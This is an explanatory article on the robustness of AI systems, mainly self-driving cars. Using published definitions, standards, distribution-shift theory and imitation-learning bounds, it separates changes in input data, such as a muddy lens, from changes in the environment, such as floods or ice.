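# Robustness of AI systems to changes in their environment and to changes in their data

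## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust?

An AI system is robust if it keeps working acceptably after a change in the data it receives or in the situation it works in. An automated car can meet both kinds of change. Suppose mud spatters the lens of its front camera. Part of every image is now brown, but the street and the right way to drive along it have not changed. If someone then cleans the lens and a night of rain leaves half a metre of water on the street, the images are sharp again, but the car has to drive differently to avoid ending up in the water.

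If a maker calls this car "robust", a buyer learns very little about how it would handle either day, because even specialists use the word differently. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, describe it as sustained performance when the environment or the task changes, and give the example of an automated car that copes with a sudden change in the road, the traffic or the weather. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of robustness-testing software, relates the word to changes in a trained model's input data. The flood is an obvious robustness problem in the first sense, but in the second, narrower sense the mud is the obvious problem, and the flood matters only to the extent that it alters the images.

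Official definitions can be looser still. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that the EU's adopted standard on neural-network robustness defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test whether a system meets that definition. Tamponi and colleagues ask anyone who claims robustness to specify what is robust and what it is robust to.

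### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give the fullest answer in *Beyond generalization*. They note that in ordinary speech "robust" describes a single thing, such as a coffee machine that rarely breaks down. They think this usage is too loose to be useful in machine learning, so they require anyone who calls a system robust to specify four things.

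The *target* is whatever must stay stable. It is usually the system's performance in use, but it can also be a single prediction or the explanation that goes with it. The target needs to be chosen with care, because a system can be stable on one measure and not on another. For example, a car's pedestrian detector with a muddy lens could still find every pedestrian by reporting pedestrians everywhere, which would make the car brake for shadows. The share of real pedestrians it finds would stay the same, but the share of its reports that are correct would fall sharply.

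The *modifier* is whatever changes, for instance the amount of mud. The *domain* is the range of changes that the claim covers. It must be limited because every model does badly on some data, and Freiesleben and Grote see little sense in a domain that includes everything. The *tolerance* is how much the target may change before the claim fails. It needs to be tighter for a tool that helps doctors make clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

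Put together, a target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

$$\text{for all } m \in D_M: \quad d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha_T$$

Here $T$ is the target as it stands under the original conditions, $M$ is the modifier, and $D_M$ is the domain, the set of permitted values $m$. The expression $T|_{do(M=m)}$ stands for the target once someone has set the modifier to $m$. The function $d_T$ measures the distance between the two states of the target, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. (A distance counts a gain as well as a loss. A tester who worries only about harm can count losses alone.)

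The *do* notation comes from the literature on causality. If a fleet's records show more missed pedestrians on days when lenses were dirty, the dirt may not be the only cause. Lenses get dirty in winter, when the sun is low and there is slush on the road, so the records mix the effect of the dirt with the effect of the season. In this example, $do(M=m)$ means that a person puts the dirt on the lens and leaves everything else unchanged. The claim is true if the target would stay stable under every such intervention, even if nobody carries them all out.

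The table fills in the four items for the two days. All its figures are invented, to show how the definition works.

| | Muddy lens | Flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| Target $T$ | Share of nearby pedestrians that the car detects | Share of trips on which the car neither stalls nor loses control |
| Modifier $M$ | Share of the lens under mud | Depth of water on the street |
| Domain $D_M$ | 0 to 20 per cent | 0 to 50 centimetres |
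| Tolerance $\alpha_T$ | 1 percentage point | 0.5 percentage points |

With a clean lens, say, the car detects 99 per cent of nearby pedestrians. With mud over a tenth of the lens, it detects 98.5 per cent, a loss of half a point, which is within the one-point tolerance. With a fifth covered, it detects 97 per cent, a loss of two points, so the car is not robust on this domain. It may well be robust on a smaller domain, from 0 to 10 per cent coverage, provided the loss stays within one point at every value in that range.

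Jensen and colleagues distinguish systems that are robust because they are invariant, meaning that they behave in the same way whatever happens, from systems that are robust because they respond suitably to what they meet. (They add systems that learn from one encounter to the next.) Invariance is often enough for a little mud, but in deep water a car stays safe only by driving differently. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of trips on a dry street pass without a stall or a loss of control. A car that drives into 40 centimetres of water might manage 60 per cent, which fails the safety test by a wide margin, while a car that stops at the water's edge and turns round keeps its 99.9 per cent. If the tester had instead measured whether the car kept to its path, the car that drove straight on would have scored perfectly. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*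 (2026) that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water.

The definition counts every value in the domain equally, so failure at one water depth makes the claim of robustness false, even if that depth almost never occurs. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which weight each case by how likely it is and can therefore look reassuring when a rare case would be disastrous. The definition also measures change from a starting point, so a detector that finds no pedestrians through a clean lens counts as robust to mud because its performance gets no worse. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and conclude that analyzing robustness is meaningful only for a model that already does well under its training conditions.

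Researchers disagree about whether robustness is a yes-or-no matter. Freiesleben and Grote say a system is robust if the target stays within the tolerance and not robust otherwise. Jensen and colleagues say systems can only be more or less robust than one another, because a change can make the task itself harder. If the target in the flood case were arrival time, even the best possible car would be late, and under a fixed tolerance it would fail because of a delay no car could avoid. Both views are compatible with the same measurements. A regulator who has to approve or refuse a car needs a threshold, while an engineer comparing two designs will learn more from the size of each loss. But the objection from Jensen and colleagues shows that a tolerance needs a justification, which should take account of what was achievable in the changed conditions.

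### Training data and the data met in use

Most AI systems are built with machine learning, in which developers fit a *model* to examples instead of writing the rules themselves. They usually divide the examples at random into three parts. They train the model on the first part, the training data, and adjust its settings using the second. They hold back the third, the test data, to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong.

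That estimate holds for new data of the same kind. Once the model is in use, its data come from wherever people use it, and conditions there can change over time, including as a result of the model's own outputs. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the statistical distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use, and they distinguish several kinds. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. A good test score is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

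### The model and the system around it

A model is one component of an AI system. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a list of objects with their positions. A car that drives itself needs much more than a model. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a joint vocabulary from the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking and accelerating, watching the surroundings, responding to events and planning manoeuvres, but not deciding where to go and when.

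An AI system and the model inside it can differ in robustness. The standard J3016 by SAE International (2021) describes a motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the lines are faded, the feature keeps working for a while by combining other sensors, using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. A model that finds lane lines in camera images might fail completely on that stretch, but the car would still stay in its lane. If the lines disappear for longer, the feature alerts a human to take over.

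Engineers have traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, including its vehicles, people and lanes. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning selects a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. This gives each stage a clear job, but the connections between stages are weak, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A perception stage may score well on a detection measure that has little to do with whether the car then plans a safe path.

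Mud affects the start of this chain. If it hides a pedestrian from perception, prediction does not track them, planning sets a path through the spot where they are standing, and control follows that path accurately. Prediction, planning and control have all worked as their designers intended. In the flood, the sensors may deliver excellent data, but perception might misclassify the water as wet tarmac. Or it might identify the water correctly and pass this on to a planning stage whose designers never provided for turning back.

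Many newer driving systems learn all the steps together, from sensor data to a planned path or the driving controls themselves, and are called *end-to-end*. Guan and colleagues explain that these systems count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts towards the final driving behaviour, and that many of them keep internal descriptions of the scene rather than being a single undivided block.

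### The operational design domain

No carmaker should claim that its car can drive anywhere in any weather. SAE International's J3016 defines an *operational design domain*, or ODD, as the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

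The word "domain" has two meanings here. In Freiesleben and Grote's definition, it means the range of one modifier in one claim, such as water from 0 to 50 centimetres deep. An operational design domain (ODD) covers everything that the designers provided for, and many separate robustness claims can apply within it. The boundary of an ODD is also less sharp than a list of restrictions suggests, because weather can change within minutes and dirt can cover lane lines. SAE International notes that such a temporary change does not necessarily take the vehicle out of its ODD. The automated system has to determine when conditions call for a fallback, which may mean handing over to a human or bringing the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

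### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Robustness tests for driving software come in two basic forms. In an *open-loop* test, also called offline testing, the software receives recorded or pre-generated inputs, and its outputs do not affect later inputs. To test the effect of mud, an engineer can take a recorded drive, add brown patches to every frame and count the pedestrians the model now misses. For a planner, the usual measure is the distance between its proposed path and the recorded driver's path. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, but they cannot measure how errors build up, how road users affect one another or whether the car can recover from a mistake.

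A test that replays recorded driving cannot show the consequences of a planner's choices. Suppose the recorded driver reached a flooded street and turned around, and the planner under test proposes to drive straight on. The test registers a large gap between the two paths, but the next frame still shows the street as the human driver saw it while turning.

In a *closed-loop* test, or online test, the system acts in a simulator or on a real road or track, and its actions affect what it meets next. *CriticalScenes* (2026) distinguishes these tests by their feedback, since the planner's predictions influence both the vehicle's motion and later observations. If the planner steers the car into the water, the next image is taken from the water, provided the simulator models it. A car that drifts slightly from the path a human would have taken gets a slightly unfamiliar view of the road, which may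 make its next output worse. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

Some tests fall between the two forms. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end driving software, generates new camera views as the tested car moves, but makes all the other vehicles follow paths recorded in real traffic. The paths are realistic and the test is repeatable, but the other vehicles cannot react. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind it keeps its recorded path and speed.

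## How does a change in the environment differ from a change in the data?

A data change alters the inputs that reach the model, but the situation and the right response to it stay the same. An environment change alters the situation, which consists of the surroundings, the rules, the other road users and the effects of the system's own actions. So the muddy lens is a data change and the flooded street is an environment change. Three questions help to classify harder cases.

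### Three questions

A tester can start by asking whether the right response changes. It does in the flood, but not when there is mud on the lens. "Right" has to mean right for a driver who knows everything relevant about the scene. Otherwise mud would also seem to change the right response, because a car that sees badly may be wise to slow down even when nothing in the street calls for slower driving.

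The next thing to ask is whether the effects of an action change. Suppose a car brakes hard at 50 kilometres an hour. Leaving reaction time aside, it stops after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a round figure for wet tarmac, the car stops in about 20 metres. If $\mu$ is 0.1, a round figure for ice, it needs about 98 metres. The software has sent the same command to the same brakes, and the car has travelled five times as far.

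The right response can change while the effects of actions stay the same. If a city bans left turns at a junction, the car should take another route, but turning the wheel still moves the car exactly as before. The reverse happens if ice forms only in the neighbouring lane of an empty road. The car should stay in its own lane, as it would have done anyway, but a lane change would now end differently. A tester who watched only the car's behaviour would not notice this difference until something forced the car to change lanes.

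Finally, would a perfect sensor remove the problem? Suppose the car had a camera that recorded the scene flawlessly from the same position as the current one. This would solve the problem of the mud but would not affect the flood, and the camera still could not measure grip or determine what the law is. The question is useful mainly because it points to a remedy. A lens wiper or a second camera may fix a problem that a perfect sensor would remove, but improving the camera will not fix a problem such as ice on the road.

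The perfect sensor works less well as a definition. Freiesleben and Grote cite research in which a small coloured patch in the scene disabled the software that self-driving cars use to track visual motion. A perfect camera would record the patch faithfully, and the software would still fail. But no driver should behave differently because of the patch, and the brakes work as before. The patch is therefore a data change, even though someone altered the scene to make it.

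When the answers conflict, the response and the effects of actions should determine which kind of change has occurred. If either of them changes, the environment has changed. If the inputs change but neither of them does, only the data have changed. If a perfect sensor would not help in that case, the problem is how the model interprets accurate inputs.

### Four cases

The data and the environment can each change without the other, which gives four combinations.

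| What changes | Example | Does the right response change? | Do the effects of an action change? | Would a perfect sensor remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data | Dirty lens | No | No | Yes |
| Only the environment | Ice that looks like wet tarmac | Yes, the car should slow down earlier | Yes, braking takes longer | No |
| Only the environment | New traffic rule that no sign announces | Yes, the car should follow the rule | No | No |
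| Both | Heavy snow | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Neither | The same street on another dry day | No | No | There is no problem to remove |

Of these changes, ice is the one that image tests are most likely to miss. Recordings from a wet morning and an icy one may look almost identical, and the perception model may detect the same cars and pedestrians in both with the same accuracy. Yet on the icy morning the car may slide through a junction. It needs another source of information, such as a thermometer or the slip of its own wheels, and it has to drive differently in response. Jensen and colleagues describe a related case, a car that learns from experience how wind-driven dust affects its braking time. Such a car would be adapting to a change in the effect of braking, whether or not the dust also changed its camera images.

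The table includes an ordinary dry day so that testers can compare the other days with it. Even ordinary days vary, so one good drive is not enough. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from a German Fraunhofer research institute, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask developers to cover all regular situations in real-world tests. For a machine that sorts apples, they suggest trying every combination of colour, variety and size.

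The mix of ordinary cases can also change. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives the example of a speech recognizer that is intended for equal numbers of men and women but is used where 80 per cent of the speakers are men. Suppose, with invented figures, that it transcribes 90 per cent of men's words correctly and 96 per cent of women's. Its average drops from 93 to 91.2 per cent, although no recording is unusual and the correct transcript of each recording is the same as before. A taxi fleet that moves from day work to night work could see a similar drop. Asking the three questions about any single case would reveal nothing new, because the change is in how often each case occurs, which is a fact about the data as a whole.

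### Weather

Heavy snow can hide parts of the scene from a driverless car's camera, both in the air and on the lens. On the ground, it covers the lane lines and lengthens the braking distance. These effects can occur separately. During a flurry over a warm road, snow obscures the camera's view but melts as it lands, so the tyres still grip. The next morning, the air may be clear but the street white and slippery. A perfect camera would help a great deal in the flurry but much less the next morning.

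Condensation inside a car's camera housing and fog in the street can produce nearly the same grey image, so nobody could tell from the image alone which had occurred. Condensation changes only the data, since other drivers can still see the car well. Fog also changes the environment by making the car harder for other drivers to see, so even a car with perfect sensors should slow down and use its lights.

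Writers on robustness classify weather differently depending on the system they have in mind. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists blur from rain and snow among data corruptions, along with changes in brightness and errors in signal transmission. That makes sense for image recognition, because weather affects a program that only names the objects in a picture by changing the picture. Jensen and colleagues count weather as part of the environment, along with roads and traffic, and describe a car that drives more slowly when snow or leaves obscure the road. Poretschkin and colleagues give weather as an example of changing environmental conditions, but list it among possible disturbances to the input, together with sensor noise and delayed data.

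Which changes matter also depends on the application. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) developed a method for arguing that an AI-based system is safe, and tried it on a driverless regional train. They observe that fog and heavy rain significantly affect the safety of such a train but are generally no concern for autonomous vehicles inside a factory building. They consider it impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, and recommend breaking it down into resistance to specific, well-defined conditions.

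For snow, that means testing its two effects separately. ISO/IEC would require testers to do this wherever possible, and also to test meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because a car can pass both separate tests and still fail when the two effects occur together. Suppose the car is again travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and detects a pedestrian 80 metres away in clear air but only 40 metres away in falling snow. On wet tarmac it stops in 20 metres, so it can stop in time during a flurry over a warm road. On a snow-covered road, with $\mu$ at 0.2, it needs 49 metres, so it can still stop in time if the air is clear. If snow is falling and also covers the road, the car needs 49 metres but has only 40.

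### Where published definitions draw the line

Most published definitions of robustness do not distinguish changes in the data from changes in the environment. This has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act does not define robustness precisely, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, and relies on standards for technical guidance.

Jensen and colleagues divide an application into a system, a task and an environment. In their example, the car is the system and the user's destination sets its task. Choosing another destination changes the task, while major construction work nearby changes the environment. The flood is clearly a change in the environment, but the muddy lens is harder to classify. Jensen and colleagues also describe a system as an algorithm or a piece of software. Under that description, the camera is outside the system, so mud on the lens is a change in the environment. If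 the system is the whole car, the mud changes the system.

They leave out changes that an adversary designs, which they class under security or resilience. They note that machine-learning researchers sometimes call changes of task or environment "distribution shift". That term could cover both mud and floods, since both make the incoming data unlike the training data, but it omits what happens when the car brakes.

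The German standards body DIN (2020) sets separate requirements for adversarial robustness and corruption robustness in its specification DIN SPEC 92001-2. According to *Robust AI*, DIN's short account of the specification, adversarial robustness concerns disturbances that someone has mathematically optimized to make an AI malfunction, for example in a targeted attack. Corruption robustness concerns natural disturbances of the signal and other losses of data quality. DIN also places distribution shift, which it calls dataset shift, under corruption robustness.

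DIN's scheme therefore classifies disturbances by their cause. Mud and an attacker's optimized patch fall into different categories, although both change the data. A flood would probably count as dataset shift, the same category as mud, if the development data contained no flooded streets. Ice that looks like wet tarmac has no obvious category because it hardly changes the data. The reason may be that the specification applies to AI modules, the software components that contain the AI algorithms. These modules receive data and return outputs, so the road itself is outside the specification's scope.

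The international standards ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology, and ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, both define robustness in terms of a system maintaining its performance "under any circumstances", according to Wang and colleagues, who worked from drafts. ISO/IEC 22989 calls robustness an ability, while ISO/IEC 25059 calls it a degree, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it should be measured. The published ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by the software-quality website arc42, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", because software engineers normally use "performance" to mean speed.

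The circumstances that ISO/IEC 25059 lists include unseen or invalid inputs, external interference and harsh environmental conditions. This definition could cover all the changes in the table of four cases, but it does not distinguish between them. One carmaker could test only noisy images and another only icy roads, and both could cite the standard. Definitions in the next edition are unlikely to resolve this. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European version of a draft on which voting closed in March 2026, defines "environment" in the ecological sense, as the air, water, land, plants, animals and people around an organization.

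The definition also narrows when people apply it to a neural network instead of a whole system. Wang and colleagues report that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 keeps the wording about any circumstances but applies it mainly to changes in the input. They call this the confined meaning of robustness and say that most existing research uses it. This meaning includes the mud and anything about the flood that a camera can record. It excludes the longer braking distance on ice, which is not part of the input to a network that receives only images.

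Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish disturbances by whether the application should be able to cope with them. They define an *application domain* as the input data that the developers expect in operation and want the system to process correctly. Developers should quantify the limit of this domain, the *application boundary*, if they can, for instance by stating how much of a pedestrian may be hidden from view. Robustness concerns disturbances inside the boundary, whether they come from a noisy sensor, a typing error or an adversary. Outside it, the system should detect that it cannot process the input, which assessors examine separately as the interception of errors. An example is when someone flies a drone in a narrow street between tall buildings, although its control system is meant for open areas.

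This scheme puts different environment changes under different headings. If a car's developers never intended it to handle floods, a flood falls under error interception, and the car can be robust in the catalogue's sense without being able to drive through water or find a way round it. A new traffic rule would fit best under another heading, which covers changes in the application's context that make a model's performance decline. But Poretschkin and colleagues include a ball that rolls into the road from behind a parked vehicle under robustness, as a rare input that the system should process correctly. The ball is an environment change because it changes the right response, which is now to brake. The icy road again has no clear place, because the image is ordinary and the model interprets it correctly. The real-world tests of the complete application that Poretschkin and colleagues ask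 for might reveal the problem.

ISO/IEC draw a similar boundary in their draft but use the word "robustness" for both sides. If a speech recognizer is designed for the German of Germany, coping with a poor microphone is in-domain robustness, while coping with Austrian German is out-of-distribution robustness, which users may want to know about even though the developers never promised to support that variety. The draft also raises the question of whether the system should keep its output unchanged after a disturbance, which ISO/IEC call "stability", or produce a different output within a given limit. This is close to asking whether the right response changes, and none of the other definitions addresses that as directly. However, the draft measures performance by how well a system turns inputs into outputs, so a tester who followed it could still overlook how the output affects the car.

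### Clinics, loans and software agents

The three questions also apply outside driving, for example to the eye-disease model in the Thai field study that Beede and colleagues published in 2020. The poor lighting there was a change in the data, because it did not alter the disease or the correct diagnosis, and a perfect camera would have removed the difficulty.

Patients can also miss out on results or treatment when every photograph is excellent. Suppose the model runs on a distant server, and the clinic has an internet connection for only half its opening hours. Patients who come while the connection is down go home without a result unless the staff have another way to grade the photographs. Or suppose the model correctly refers a patient to a specialist, but the nearest one is a day's journey away and the patient never goes. The same referral would have led to treatment in a city hospital.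 Both are changes in the environment, and neither would lower the model's accuracy on the photographs it grades.

The lighting problem can also lead to an environment problem. When the model fails to grade a photograph, the staff have to decide whether to take another one or send the patient elsewhere, and the drawbacks of each choice depend on the clinic. A better lamp would prevent many of these decisions, but the remaining ones would be no easier.

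Freiesleben and Grote mention another medical model, which diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the images. In a hospital whose images have no hooks, the same signs in the lungs still indicate pneumonia. A perfect X-ray machine would not help, because the missing hooks are not a defect in the image. As with the coloured patch, the change is in the data, and it exposes a fault in the model.

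Their example of a loan model works the other way round. The model estimates how likely applicants are to default, and at first it treats different social groups fairly. After a few months, people from privileged groups have learned to game it, and marginalized groups pay higher interest rates. An application that used to indicate a low risk may no longer do so, which means the right response to the same form has changed. The forms might still look normal, much as in the case of ice that looks like wet tarmac. Here, though, the use of the model caused the change.

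Software agents, in which a language model carries out tasks by operating web pages and other software, raise a further difficulty. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. If another user asks for the same ticket in different words, only the data have changed. If the railway now sells its cheapest tickets only to people with a discount card, the agent should buy a different ticket for a user without a card, even though the request is the same. And if a button that used to put a ticket in the basket now buys it immediately, the effect of a click has changed.

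The two kinds of change are hard to separate when an agent both reads a web page and acts on it. New colours on the page are a data change. A new layout often changes both the data and the environment, because the agent receives a different page and has to click in a different place. A button that looks the same but does something new changes the environment but not the data. Rewording the request would not show how the agent copes with that button. A tester would have to keep the request the same, change what the button does, and let the agent click on it.

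## Can the difference be stated mathematically?

The usual mathematics of distribution shift captures part of the difference, but it describes a model that only makes predictions. A self-driving car also acts on its predictions, so a full statement has to describe the situation, the car's actions and their effects.

### Shifts in a prediction problem

Let $x$ be an input, such as a camera image, and let $y$ be the correct output for it, such as "flooded" or "not flooded". The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into factors in two ways:

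$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Distribution shifts are named after the factor that changes. In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. If a fleet switches to cameras with warmer colours, the images look different, but each one still shows whether the street is under water. In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. After a wet night, more streets are under water, but flooded streets look the same as before. In *concept shift*, $P(y \mid x)$ changes but $P(x)$ stays the same, so the same input needs a different output. If $y$ is the list of permitted turns at a junction, a new ban on left turns causes concept shift.

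Label shift can make a model wrong about images that it used to judge well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smooth, dark road surface appears in 90 per cent of images of flooded streets and 5 per cent of images of other streets. If 1 per cent of streets are flooded, Bayes' theorem gives a 15 per cent chance that an image with such a surface shows a flood. If 30 per cent are flooded, the chance rises to 89 per cent, but a model trained in dry weather, when 1 per cent were flooded, would still estimate it at 15 per cent.

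Writers do not always keep to these definitions. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with a model that uses data from 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated several times, and a dry cough and a loss of smell were less common among infected people. That is a change in $P(x \mid y)$, which stays fixed under the strict definition of label shift.

None of the three shifts corresponds exactly to a data change or an environment change. Suppose a knock turns a car's camera a few degrees to one side. An image that used to mean "pedestrian straight ahead" now means "pedestrian slightly to the left", so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. A new traffic rule also changes $P(y \mid x)$, but it is an environment change, while the knock is a data change. The type of shift also depends on the choice of $y$. Ice that looks like wet tarmac causes no shift for a model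 that lists vehicles and pedestrians, but it causes concept shift if $y$ is a safe speed.

### The objection that everything is distribution shift

A sceptic might say that the term "environment change" is unnecessary. Hornischer (2025) observes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that AI researchers usually take robustness to mean some form of immunity to distribution shift. His examples include a sticker on a stop sign and loan applicants who adjust their details to suit a bank's model. On this view, a flood and a muddy lens are both changes in $P(x,y)$ for the car. Engineers could collect images of flooded streets, label them with the right responses, measure the model's error and retrain it if the error is too high.

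This is sound advice for a model that only labels images, because its outputs do not affect which image comes next. A car's actions, however, affect which images it receives. Let $\pi$ be the car's *policy*, the rule that selects an action from the inputs received so far. The distribution of inputs depends on the policy as well as on the street, so it should be written $P_\pi(x)$. Two cars with different policies will collect different images in the same flooded district, so the flood alone does not determine the data.

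Suppose engineers send a careful human driver to record a hundred trips there. She turns round at the edge of the water every time, so the recordings contain no view from inside the water and no stalled engine. If a car trained on these recordings misjudges a single puddle, it has no examples of the situation it is in. The engineers can record that car's trips too, but the retrained car will drive differently and meet different situations again. A fixed dataset represents the new environment only as one policy encountered it.

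### How errors compound

The consequences can be severe, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed. In imitation learning, developers train a model to copy an expert's actions in recorded situations. Suppose a task takes $H$ decisions (its *horizon*), each with a cost between 0 and 1. The model departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert met. If its mistakes had no influence on later inputs, the model would make $H\epsilon$ mistakes on average. Because they do have an influence, the guarantee is much weaker:

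$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the model's policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's.

The square arises because $\epsilon$ measures the error rate only in situations the expert encountered. One mistake can put the car in a situation the expert never encountered, and in the worst case the car then gets every remaining decision wrong. The first mistake could happen at any of $H$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and it can lead to errors on up to $H$ steps. Multiplying these three factors gives $H^2\epsilon$.

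A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has $H = 600$. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the model makes an average of 0.06 mistakes per drive on recordings of the expert. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it makes an average of about 18 when it drives by itself, compared with a bound of 36. Over two minutes, the average on recordings doubles to 0.12, but the average when it drives by itself rises to about 69. This is one way a planner's open-loop score can look much better than its closed-loop score.

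In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth, and they propose a remedy called DAgger. The developers repeatedly let the model act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data and retrain. The extra cost is then roughly $uH\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately.

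If the car has drifted a few centimetres from the middle of its lane, the expert can correct this at once, and $u$ is small. If it has driven into deep water, the expert may be unable to do anything, and $u$ can be as large as $H$, so the bound again grows with the square of $H$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) concludes that, in the worst case, methods that keep consulting the expert do no better than plain imitation.

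Later work has both raised and lowered the exponent. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain imitation's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to $H$ if developers train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to the expert's action. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy is used for every time step, and that the model can match the expert exactly. They also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they scaled the rewards to allow for longer tasks, the shortfall did not grow with $H$.

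Results for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, are less encouraging. A model almost never reproduces an angle exactly, so an analysis based on the probability of a wrong action does not apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves, if both the expert and the imitator respond smoothly and without randomness.

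Their proof, which bears directly on the sceptic's objection, uses two environments, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert well. So any policy that imitates well on the recorded data makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors there grow exponentially. The imitator can avoid this result by committing to several actions at a time or by using a more elaborate kind of randomness. Plain imitation also works if the expert corrects disturbances and the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

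That last exception shows that the objection is partly right. Broad data can make up for much of the missing interaction. And if the car and its software are fixed, each environment produces a single distribution over whole drives, so a change of environment is a shift from one distribution to another. Testers rely on this when they estimate a failure rate from a sample of closed-loop drives. But it is a mistake to treat drives recorded under one policy as data about another.

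Freiesleben and Grote allow for this dependence, saying that a model's predictions can change the data distribution it is applied to. They note that retraining starts the cycle again. The cycle can settle into a state where the model performs well on the data that results from its own predictions, but only under very demanding conditions.

### Observations, transitions, rewards and starting states

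A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a standard model of a system that acts without full knowledge of its situation. At each step the world is in a *state* $s$, which includes everything that matters for driving, such as the positions and speeds of all road users and the depth of any water. The car receives only an *observation* $o$, such as a set of images, with probability $O(o \mid s)$. The policy uses the observations so far to select an *action* $a$.

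The next state is then $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, called the *transition probability*, and the car receives a *reward* $r(s,a,s')$. The reward might be small and positive for progress, and very large and negative for a crash. The probability that a trip starts in state $s$ is $p_0(s)$. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

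Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, defines the version without the observation function, a Markov decision process or MDP, in which the system receives the true state. He measures a policy by its expected total reward. With the observation function included, this is

$$V(\pi; O, p, r, p_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\big]$$

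where $R_t$ is the reward that the car earns at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. A data change replaces $O$ and leaves the other three pieces alone. An environment change replaces $p$, $r$ or $p_0$.

| Piece | What it describes | Example of a change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $O(o \mid s)$ | What the sensors deliver in a given state | Mud on the lens | Data |
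| $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | What happens after an action | Ice, or drivers who leave smaller gaps | Environment |
| $r(s,a,s')$ | How good or bad the outcome is | A ban on left turns | Environment |
| $p_0(s)$ | Where trips begin | More trips start in a flooded street | Environment |

Other road users belong in the transitions because the car does not control them, and their next actions depend partly on what the car does. If a fleet moves to a city where drivers rarely let anyone merge, the same signal and gentle steering lead to a different next state. Heavy snow and fog change both $O$ and $p$.

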